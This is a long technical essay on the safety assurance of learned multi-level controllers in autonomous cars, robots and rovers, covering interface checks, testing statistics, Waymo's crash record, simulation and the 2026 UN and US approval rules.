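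Some requests are impossible to carry out. To move a car sideways by a distance $d$ in time $T$, starting and ending without any sideways motion, the tyres have to provide a lateral acceleration of at least

$$a = \frac{4d}{T^2}$$

Moving a car 3.5 metres sideways into the next lane in two seconds requires a lateral acceleration of 3.5 m/s². If the tyres can provide 6 m/s² on a dry road but only 3 m/s² on a wet one, the car can change lanes that quickly only when the road is dry. A manoeuvre level trained on dry roads may still request the same lane change in rain. After two seconds on the wet road, the car has moved at most 3 metres sideways and is at least half a metre short. By then, the manoeuvre level may have moved on to its next decision, which assumes that the lane change is complete.

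To fix this, the lower level must report when a request is infeasible, and the upper level must have a response ready. Three seconds would be enough for this lane change even on a wet road, since the required acceleration would then be only about 1.6 m/s². But a learned upper level uses such a report only if its training included situations in which the lower level rejected requests.

### A plan that the robot ignored

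In all these examples, the lower level at least tries to follow the upper one. Xie and colleagues measured whether this is true of a robot whose lower level also receives visual information. They adapted π0.5, an existing model for controlling robots, so that a large planner writes a list of waypoints, each with a target arm position, a gripper command and a duration. A smaller network, the executor, turns each waypoint into movements. The executor also receives the planner's internal representation of the camera images and the instruction.

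Their test was to erase the target. They replaced each target position with the position in which that stretch of movement began, which amounts to telling the arm to go nowhere, and left all other inputs unchanged. They then measured two quantities. Utility, $U$, is the drop in the success rate when the targets are missing. Sensitivity, $S$, compares the effect of the target with the effect of chance, because the executor starts each movement from random noise:

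$$S = \frac{\text{change in movement when the target changes}}{\text{change in movement when only the noise changes}}$$

In the original design, $S$ was 0.6% and $U$ was zero. The robot succeeded in 91% of 500 simulated runs with the planned targets and just as often without them. Changing the main camera image affected the movements 281% as much as noise did, and changing the instruction affected them 158% as much. The executor relied on the images and the instruction, responding a little to the planned duration and hardly at all to the planned position.

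Anyone reading the robot's log would have seen a sensible plan followed by a sensible movement, and would probably have concluded that the plan caused the movement. But training had not required the executor to use the plan, because the images and the plan nearly always indicated the same movement in the demonstrations. The same could happen in a car. If the light is green whenever the planner tells the car to go, a steering network that also receives the camera image can learn to go on green. The problem appears only when following the plan matters most, as when the planner orders a stop at a green light, perhaps for an ambulance.

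Xie and colleagues first tried feeding the target directly into every layer of the executor. That made things much worse.

| How the executor receives the target | Sensitivity to the target | Success with the plan | Drop when targets are erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one more input | 0.6% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Directly into every layer | 348% | 15% | 14 points |
| Into every layer, with restrictions | 42.6% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

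The unrestricted version failed because it learned a shortcut. The distance from the current position to the target is roughly the sum of the movements the executor should produce, so in training the network could get the right answer by dividing up that distance, without using the images. In use, it followed slightly wrong targets without correcting them. The restricted version adds random errors to the targets during training, leaves out the target 15% of the time, and lets the direct route influence only the rough shape of a movement. The network then has to use both the target and the images.

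The evidence is limited because the main results come from simulated robot arms, Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, and the middle row of the table used a slower kind of planner than the others. On a real two-armed robot, the original design succeeded in 48 of 60 trials, a version with faster planning in 46, and the final version in 51. These differences are too small to mean much. The gain in speed is much clearer, with planning time falling from 1,094 to 125 milliseconds and the arms moving 66% of the time instead of 29%.

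Even the best version still succeeded in about 89% of runs with the targets erased, so it can finish a task without following its plan. That helps when the plan is poor, but it undermines any safety argument based on checking the plan. If a monitor approves only waypoints that stay clear of a person, the executor could still ignore them and move the arm too close, so the monitor has to check the movement itself.

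### Shared backbones

The planner and executor in that robot also share a network, since the executor uses image features that the planner's network computes. Engineers call such a shared network a backbone and the smaller networks that use its features heads. A backbone saves computing power, which is scarce in a car and scarcer in a drone, and each head benefits from what the backbone learned for the others.

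Heads that share a backbone can fail together, even if a diagram shows them as separate modules. Suppose one head lists objects, another marks the road surface that is free to drive on, and the designer plans to stop the car whenever they disagree. If the backbone's features barely distinguish a person lying on the road from a patch of tar, the first head lists no object and the second marks the road as free. They agree, so the car drives on. Because the two failures have a common cause, the chance of both heads failing is close to the chance of one failing.

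Shared weights also connect the heads during training. If developers retrain the backbone to improve the free-space head, the object head receives different features, even though its own weights haven't changed. Knowledge insulation can limit this by stopping the training signals of the robot's executor from changing the backbone. Xie and colleagues chose not to use it. Insulation would keep executor training from altering the planner, but it wouldn't stop the planner and executor from both failing on the same misleading image.

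Engineers can measure how much two heads share by disturbing the features at the point where the heads divide, or by feeding in images known to confuse one head, and counting how often both fail. If joint failures are far more frequent than they would be if the heads failed independently, engineers should count the heads as one component in the safety argument. Waymo's preference for fewer, larger models makes this measurement more important, because merging models can turn two safeguards into one while the system diagram still shows two.

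### When a boundary can carry a safety claim

An assessor can use five questions to decide whether a boundary between modules can support a safety claim:

1. Does the signal control what happens next? Engineers can replace or erase it, hold everything else fixed, and measure whether the vehicle's behaviour changes as it should.
2. Can a program check the signal? A path in metres and seconds qualifies, but a list of numbers whose meaning the network invented doesn't.
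3. Does the evidence cover every signal that the interface permits, or only those that the old version happened to send?
4. Can the two sides fail separately? If they share a backbone, a camera or a map, the claim has to exclude faults in the shared part.
5. What happens when the receiving side can't comply, or when two commands conflict? There has to be a written order of priorities, with tests for each conflict.

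The Perseverance rover's clearance check does well. The rover drives only along a path the check has approved, the path is described in ordinary geometry, and the check works for any path, including one that a learned ranking has put first. If no path passes, the rover stops. The fourth question is the only problem, because the ranking and the check use the same height map. The boundary can therefore support the claim that the rover stays within its tilt limits, provided the map is accurate.

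Waymo's priority function failed on the third question because it had worked only with the old predictions, and on the fifth because getting out of the way took priority over waiting for the bus. Xie and colleagues' original robot failed on the first question. Its waypoints were easy to read, so they could have misled an assessor who began with the second question.

In Waymo's present design, the list of detected objects is a poor place to make a safety claim, because the network that plans the trajectory also receives information that bypasses the list. The trajectory is a better place, because everything the network uses can affect the car's motion only through it, and the onboard validation layer checks it. But to reject a trajectory that passes a stopped school bus, the layer needs information that the bus's lights are flashing. Waymo described this layer in December 2025, and by its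 own account police were still citing its cars for passing school buses until about March, so the check evidently didn't catch every illegal pass.

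## How much testing is enough

Well-tested interfaces make some failures easier to prevent or find, but an assessor also needs to know how often the finished vehicle will crash. The obvious way is to drive it and count the crashes, which requires an enormous distance because serious accidents are rare even with human drivers.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every mile carries the same small probability $p$ of a failure, whatever happened in earlier miles. The probability of driving $n$ miles without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. If some rate would make a clean record less than 5% likely, the record rules out that rate at 95% confidence. The limit is where

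$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. So $n$ miles without a failure support a claim that the rate is at most $3/n$. This is why it takes about 3,000 clean runs to show a failure rate below one in a thousand.

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test, whoever caused it, would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the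 human rate. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

Measuring a bad controller's crash rate takes far fewer miles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Autoware, the open-source driving system, crashed about once every 330 miles in testing, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, 32,000 miles would be enough to estimate it to within 20%.

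The target for airliners is stricter. American and European guidance says that a system failure likely to destroy the aircraft should happen at most about once in a billion flight hours ($10^{-9}$ per hour). Showing this by flying would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or over 300 years with 1,000 aircraft constantly in the air. Regulators derived the target from past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. Dividing that rate among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures gives $10^{-9}$ for each.

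Manufacturers calculate this rate from the failure rates of individual parts and the independence of duplicated ones, rather than trying to demonstrate it in test flights. For software, they follow a strict development process instead of assigning a probability of failure. Neither method transfers easily to a trained network, which has no parts that wear out and no lines of code to trace to requirements.

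The $10^{-9}$ target covers large transport aeroplanes, and regulators accept higher rates for many smaller ones. Most small drones have no such target. The basic American rules for drones under 55 pounds don't require an airworthiness certificate. They limit height and flights over people, and require the pilot to keep the drone in sight. In Europe, drones used for riskier flights face stricter requirements the more harm they could do to people below. If an authority asked for at most one loss of control in 10,000 hours, 30,000 hours without one would be enough. A hundred drones flying ten hours a day could fly them in a month.

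All these calculations assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Strictly speaking, testing has to start again from zero after every software update.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The human benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. It also adds an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, uses this approach over 56.7 million miles.

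On these figures, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
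| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The 95% reduction in serious crashes works out at three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because three is a small number, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, about 85% to 99% by the usual exact method. For all injury crashes, of which there were about 183, the interval is roughly 79% to 85%. These intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not errors in the human benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of unreported crashes.

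Time of day could also distort the comparison, since human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues adjusted for this in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, using Waymo's first 127 million miles. They found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer serious ones (78% to 100%). The adjustment favours Waymo because its cars drive more than average at dangerous times.

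Several of these researchers work for Waymo, so an independent study is useful. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote one, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. They read the crash reports that companies had filed up to the end of 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (interval 60% to 75%).

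The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and the small sample from Austin showed no improvement. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but it was based on three crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's newer figures for cyclists, which cover over five times the distance, are much better.

The size of Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends on the human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and its weighting towards busy districts probably explains much of the rest. Waymo's own crash rate also differs between the two analyses, because Teoh and colleagues excluded minor crashes. One analysis finds a 90% reduction and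 the other 76%, so the conclusion that Waymo has fewer injury crashes there holds with either benchmark.

Injury comparisons are also biased because robotaxis often have nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% for cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes are also down by 82%. This is a good reply, but it doesn't remove the bias from the injury figures.

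None of this settles how Waymo compares with human drivers on deaths. Philip Koopman said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that settling it would take about a billion miles, and that most of the data come from places with good driving conditions. Waymo agrees that it doesn't have enough miles yet. In the IIHS data, human drivers on surface streets were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars had been in two, that could still be chance, because a fleet only as safe as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time.

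### What an average can hide

Waymo's figures combine every software release since its driverless service began. Waymo says that splitting the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and that it uses a separate process to judge each new release. Combining releases is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but it gives limited information about the software in the cars today.

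Suppose one software release drives 24 million miles before the next replaces it. At Waymo's average rate, it would have about 0.27 serious crashes. A release ten times as dangerous would have 2.7 on average, but about a quarter of the time it would have none or one. With so few crashes, the average across all releases would hardly change, because these miles are less than a tenth of the total.

An average also combines different situations. If a share $w_i$ of the miles takes place in situation $i$, where the crash rate is $\lambda_i$, the overall rate is

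$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i$$

A rare situation has a tiny $w_i$, so even a high rate there barely changes the total. Suppose a fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles and illegally passes one in 50 of them. Over 271 million miles, it commits about 270 violations. If one violation in 1,000 injures a child, the expected number of injuries is about 0.3, compared with a total of 183 injury crashes. A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a fault that regulators should require its operator to fix.

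The violations behind Waymo's school-bus recall caused no reported collisions, so they don't appear in its crash statistics. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it also leaves out the freeway recalls.

### Finding rare failures faster

Testers can cover less distance by choosing which situations to test. One approach, called scenario coverage, is to list the factors that matter, such as lighting, road surface and the speed of a crossing pedestrian, and test combinations of them. Ten factors with five values each give nearly 10 million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values from different factors, which should expose most failures if most need only two factors to coincide. But scenario coverage doesn't measure how often each combination occurs on the road, so the share of tests a controller fails isn't its failure rate there.

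Importance sampling does produce a rate. Testers simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then give each result a weight that corrects for this:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability on the road}}{\text{probability in the test}}$$

Suppose one in 10,000 cars that cut in front leaves a gap of less than 5 metres, and testers make half of 1,000 simulated cut-ins that short. The vehicle crashes in 100 of the 500 short ones and in none of the others. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is

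$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{1000} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

or one crash in 50,000 cut-ins. Without the weighting, testers would need about 5 million runs to see 100 crashes.

This estimate assumes that the testers know which cut-ins are dangerous. They ran only 500 ordinary cut-ins, and 500 runs without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of up to 0.6%, 300 times the estimate. A single crash in those runs would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimated rate a hundredfold. The estimate also depends on the road data, because if short gaps are twice as common as the data show, crashes are too.

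Adaptive stress testing searches for failures automatically. A reinforcement-learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise and the movements of pedestrians, and earns a reward for causing a crash. It also loses reward for improbable disturbances. Among the disturbance sequences $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that end in failure, it looks for the one that maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t)$$

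A search for failures can be designed to favour plausible ones, such as the car hitting a pedestrian who hesitates while the position estimate is 30 centimetres off. Otherwise, it might find only that the car hits a pedestrian who sprints into its side. Researchers developed this method for aircraft collision avoidance. It gives engineers a fault to repair but no failure rate, and a search that finds no failures doesn't show that the vehicle is safe.

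Once there are recordings of a vehicle's behaviour, a program can check them against rules in signal temporal logic, the notation with time limits used earlier for the cruise controller. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, designed a method for regulators who can't inspect a controller's internals. Each rule gives a run a score for how comfortably the robot kept it. For a speed limit of 90 km/h, the score could be

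$$\rho = \min_t\,(90 - v_t)$$

so a run that peaks at 85 km/h scores 5 and one that peaks at 101 scores −11. The method reports how many runs pass, the worst score and the average score of the violations, and designers use these to adjust the reward and retrain.

Sakano and colleagues checked 100 runs each of a car in a Mario Kart game and a simulated wheeled robot against six rules. After retraining, more runs satisfied each rule, with an average gain of 39.5 percentage points calculated from the rule-by-rule figures (the paper's headline figure is 43.8%). But the pass rate alone isn't enough. For the rule about returning to the track, it rose from 8% to 99%, yet the one remaining violation was as bad as the worst before retraining. With one failure in 100 runs, the true failure rate could also be nearly 5%.

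ROVER evaluates whatever runs it receives. Sakano and colleagues say it doesn't address coverage or rare events, so testers would have to combine it with one of the search methods above.

### Checking the simulator

Millions of simulated miles are useful only if the controller is likely to make the same mistakes in the simulator as on the road. When Sakano and colleagues ran their controllers on a real robot, it turned more often than in simulation. In the F-16 tests described earlier, the jet exceeded its g-limits because the model of its actuators was too simple.

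Engineers can measure such a gap by running the same scenarios on a track and in the simulator. Suppose they compare the car's smallest distance to a dummy pedestrian in 30 pairs of runs and find that the simulator overestimates it by 0.3 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. A simulated clearance of 0.5 metres then means about 0.2 metres on the track, on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the car would touch the dummy about 16% of the time. Requiring 0.7 metres in the simulator would reduce this to about 2%.

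Thirty pairs provide little information about rare errors, and the correction applies only to the conditions on the track that day. Engineers should therefore repeat the comparison in rain and at night, and compare individual levels of the controller as well as the final distance. A simulator that gives the planner a perfect list of objects leaves out the errors that real perception makes. A simulator that produces camera images tests both perception and the planner, but only if the network misses pedestrians in them as often as in real images. Engineers can also reconstruct real near misses and check whether the old software makes the same mistake.

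Simulation is the only way to get much evidence about deaths before a fleet has driven billions of miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But because the study included only crashes that humans had, it can't reveal situations in which the software would crash and a human wouldn't.

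### Tests that need the whole stack

Testing each level separately takes less work, but it covers few combinations of conditions. If each of four levels has ten conditions worth testing, there are 40 separate tests and 10,000 combinations. Most of the combinations are harmless, and contracts can rule out many of them. The following cases still need to be tested with every level running together, preferably on the vehicle's own computer.

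| What to test | Why separate tests can miss a failure |
|---|---|
| Timing under full load | Each level meets its deadline when it has the processor to itself |
| Several errors at once | Late perception, a tight path and worn tyres may each be within limits |
| Switching to the fallback and back | The fallback starts from a speed and position that another level left it in |
| A command the vehicle can't carry out | The level above must receive the rejection and have another plan |
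| Two rules in conflict | Each function behaves correctly until another gives the opposite order |

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware this way, both in simulation and on the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. Autoware demonstrated only 6 of 14 basic driving competencies. The tests also exposed unsafe situations that nobody had previously identified.

Full-stack tests are poor at locating faults, though, so engineers need both kinds.

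### After an update

After a change, engineers first do an impact analysis, listing every component that receives the changed signal, directly or indirectly, and every test result that relied on the old behaviour. For a retrained network, they also compare the old and new versions on recorded scenes, and they treat a change to the backbone as a change to every head.

Regression tests come next. They rerun earlier scenarios to check that the new version hasn't lost an ability. The set should include every past crash, near miss and recall. Developers also need scenarios they never use for training or tuning. Otherwise the software may improve on the test set without improving on the road.

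The new version can then run in the cars in shadow mode, meaning that the old version drives while a program records where the new one would have acted differently. In the school-bus case, this might have shown the new version planning to move away from a bus while the old version waited. Shadow mode can't show what would have happened next, because other road users react to the old version, so it is better at exposing bad decisions than at measuring crash rates.

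After that, a company can release the update to a small part of its fleet. Crashes are too rare to show whether the update is safe at this stage, since the expected number of injury crashes in 100,000 miles is 0.07 at Waymo's average rate. Hard braking might happen once every 1,000 miles, so the same distance gives about 100 events, and a rise to 150 would be very unlikely to be chance. But counting hard braking only detects faults that cause it. In the school-bus example above, a fleet would commit one violation per million miles, so a hundred cars each driving 150 miles a day would take over two months on average to produce one, and they would produce none during the school holidays. Finding faults of this kind requires a deliberate test with a bus.

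The company should set its stopping criteria before the release, when there is less pressure to explain away a bad result. Some events should stop the release immediately, such as a car passing a school bus or entering a closed lane. For common events, the threshold has to allow for repeated checking. If engineers check daily and stop the release whenever a count that high would occur by chance only 5% of the time, a harmless update has a 79% chance of being stopped within 30 days. With a daily threshold of 0.1%, the chance is about 3%. Stopping the release must also return the cars to a version that works with the current maps and the controller's other levels.

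Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that the company applies before safety-relevant updates, new service areas and new vehicles. Senior committees review the results. Waymo rightly says that no single measure is enough, but the announcement doesn't state the thresholds for passing. Outsiders therefore can't use it to judge how strict the process is, or why the release that led to the school-bus recall passed.

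### Testing a single rover

A space agency has too few rovers to gather failure statistics from a fleet. If a rover completes 500 drives without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% per drive under the zero-failure bound. At that rate, it would have only a 5% chance of completing another 500 without one. Because a clean record alone can't guarantee that the next 500 drives will be safe, rover engineers rely more on physical understanding and on measurements from each drive.

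Rover engineers can test the navigation software in simulation on thousands of arrangements of rocks and slopes, including terrain reconstructed from the rover's photographs. They can also test it with real cameras, motors and delays on a full-scale twin of Perseverance at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Earth's gravity is over two and a half times that of Mars, so a full-weight twin presses harder into sand than the rover does on Mars. For Curiosity, the laboratory therefore also built a stripped-down test rover that weighs about as much on Earth as Curiosity does on Mars. Tests with these vehicles still cannot reproduce every Martian soil.

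Operators manage the remaining uncertainty by extending the rover's driving gradually. Perseverance's first drive on Mars, in March 2021, covered about 6.5 metres. On each drive, engineers can compare the predicted tilt and wheel slip with the rover's measurements. Suppose the model predicts 10% slip on a 10-degree slope, but the rover slips by 25%. Even if the drive succeeds, engineers have reason to correct the model before they allow a 15-degree slope. If several drives stay within the prediction, they can raise the slope limit a little and have the rover stop automatically when slip exceeds the predicted value.

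Pass-or-fail results from a few dozen drives give little information, but these measurements show how much margin each drive used. They are less useful when the ground changes suddenly, as it did when Spirit's wheels broke through a crust over soft sand.

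## Approval of self-driving cars

A carmaker with good results from all these tests still needs legal permission to put the car on the road. Under the European Union's system, called type approval, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator acts afterwards if it finds a defect. The UN rules of 24 June 2026 come in two versions, with much the same requirements, because they have to work with both systems.

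### What the UN rules require

One version, the Global Technical Regulation (GTR), falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's type approvals. Vehicle rules usually specify a test and a pass mark, such as a maximum stopping distance. The new rules rely less on such tests than on the manufacturer's own safety management, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). Sidley and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describe five main requirements:

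- **A safety management system.** The manufacturer needs procedures that cover development, production and use on the road, with regular internal and external audits.
- **A safety case.** It must show that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk in its stated operating domain.
- **Credible tests.** The manufacturer combines simulation, track tests and road tests, and must know the limits of its simulator. Authorities can demand demonstrations or further tests.
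- **Reporting in service.** The manufacturer monitors its cars, investigates safety problems and reports them.
- **Data storage.** Each car records safety-related data in a standard format that investigators can retrieve.

The requirements for driving behaviour are qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Two authorities could therefore accept different crash rates. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need a common understanding of "safety" and "risk" to communicate.

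*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the association of European parts suppliers, calls the UN framework "strictly technology-neutral". A manufacturer can use a learned planner or a hand-written one, and has to show the same result for either. This neutrality keeps the rules from going out of date, but leaves open how much evidence about a network is enough.

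The rules cover normal driving, critical situations and failures. If the system can't continue, its fallback must bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition", typically a stop. Much of the detail is in a guidance document that was still a draft in May 2026. Proposals for it, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, show that much is left to judgment. The European Commission proposed that manufacturers explain which fallback scenarios they tested and why they tested that many, but it dropped an earlier reference to statistical methods. Another proposal would require a root-cause analysis of any collision during approval tests. If the driving system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause. For a learned multi-level controller, this would make fault isolation part of the approval process.

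A late amendment to the GTR, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), sets the required recording interval for camera images at seven seconds before to seven seconds after the event. If the impact had triggered such a recording in the Cruise crash, it would have shown the robotaxi driving off with the pedestrian underneath, but it would have ended 1.8 seconds before the car came to rest.

The working group plans to address remote assistance, system updates and the thresholds for those updates later. Of these, updates matter most for learned controllers, because retraining one level can invalidate the evidence for another. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 156, already requires manufacturers to check whether a software update affects an approved system, but someone still has to decide whether new weights for a prediction network count as a minor change. The FIA, the international federation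 of motoring clubs, welcomed the new rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 was still listed as a draft in a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), although UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the June vote. The regulation will become law among the members of the 1958 agreement on about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object within the six months before then. Any member can also decline to apply it from that date.

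| | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Regulation No. 185 expected from about 30 January 2027; the EU's own approval rule already applies |
| Japan | Regulation No. 185 expected from the same date |
| United Kingdom | The same date, with a separate national authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
| China | Drafting a national rule based on the GTR, with more detailed provisions |
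| United States | Voted for the GTR, which changes no American law by itself |

The EU's existing rule is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), most recently consolidated in March 2026. It covers safety management, traffic scenarios, simulation and reporting, so European authorities have some practice with this kind of approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's representative described China's national rule at a UN meeting in January.

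Countries that have signed the 1998 agreement should start a domestic process to adopt some or all of the GTR. If they decide they can't, they explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, and a track test can't measure "no unreasonable risk".

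### The American system

Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not yet how an automated system drives. A company that adds a learned controller to an ordinary car can certify that the car meets the equipment standards without first getting federal approval for the controller.

A car without a steering wheel or pedals may not meet those standards, so its maker needs an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new way of granting exemptions, in which the agency sets operating conditions that it can loosen or tighten as the system changes, instead of fixing them for the life of the vehicle. This suits software that is updated every few months. Techdirt reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received an exemption in the summer of 2026. It also reports that NHTSA was investigating Tesla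 over its Cybercab robotaxis in Austin, because Tesla had not gone through the exemption process for them.

After release, NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Between June and the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. From June 2025 to July 2026, the agency's follow-up on crash reports, including those for driver-assistance systems, contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. The reporting order covers only crashes, so companies would not have had to report a car that passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

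NHTSA began work in March 2026 on performance requirements for automated driving. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the work is meant to address road mishaps. The process is at an early stage, and the agency planned to ask in October for public comment on how to assess driving skills. It has also previewed guidance on safety cases and remote operation, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

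Other federal proposals have moved faster. *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that in late October NHTSA proposed special identification lights for vehicles that drive themselves and the removal of unnecessary manual controls. In November, the agency proposed delaying a rule on automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 2031. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) describes the rule, which sets an objective standard by requiring the brakes to intervene at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian. Passing both tests would not show that a learned controller can avoid other hazards, such as a flooded road.

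Congress is considering safety cases too. In May, a House committee voted 62–2 for a transport bill with a section on driverless trucks. Manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The bill still needed votes in the full House and the Senate.

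States decide where driverless cars may operate. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates paid rides. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) covers a newer law in Texas. A state can act quickly, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways, but it can't order changes to a car's design.

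### What each standard adds

Engineers use technical standards for detailed guidance on producing the evidence, which neither system provides. Manufacturers can cite these standards in a safety case. In each example below, a learned manoeuvre level should wait for a pedestrian.

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from faults in electronics and software | A memory error changes "yield" to "proceed" |
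| ISO 21448 | Harm when nothing is broken | The level works as built but misjudges a person pushing a bicycle |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their data | The training data contain few people pushing bicycles |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole vehicle | The argument has to cover all three causes and how they interact |

ISO 26262 works well for the computer that runs a neural network but poorly for the network's decisions. ISO 21448 covers those decisions. It has engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and reduce the number of unknown dangerous situations. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for collecting, labelling and checking data, and for monitoring a network after release. UL 4600, written mainly by Philip Koopman, lists topics that a safety case has to address and calls for independent assessment, but it sets no crash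 rate.

A newer document, ISO/TS 5083, gives guidance on a layered safety case for automated driving. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems already in operation or development when it was published, so it doesn't cover the robotaxis then in service.

Multi-level controllers are difficult to assess because a single accident can fall under several standards at once. In the school-bus recall, a changed prediction triggered an older function. The predictor and the older function could both have been free of faults as ISO 26262 defines them, and a review of the predictor's training data might have found nothing wrong. Only a safety argument for the whole vehicle would have had to cover the connection between the two functions.

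### Sharing a strict requirement

ISO 26262 grades requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D. Engineers rate how severe the harm would be (1 to 3), how often the situation arises (1 to 4) and how hard it would be for someone to prevent the harm (1 to 3). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management (QM).

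A fault that makes a car turn into an occupied crossing could kill someone (severity 3), and city cars frequently turn across crossings (exposure 4). An attentive driver could usually brake (controllability 2), which brings the total to 9 and the requirement to ASIL C. A driverless car has nobody to brake (controllability 3), so the total is 10 and the requirement rises to ASIL D.

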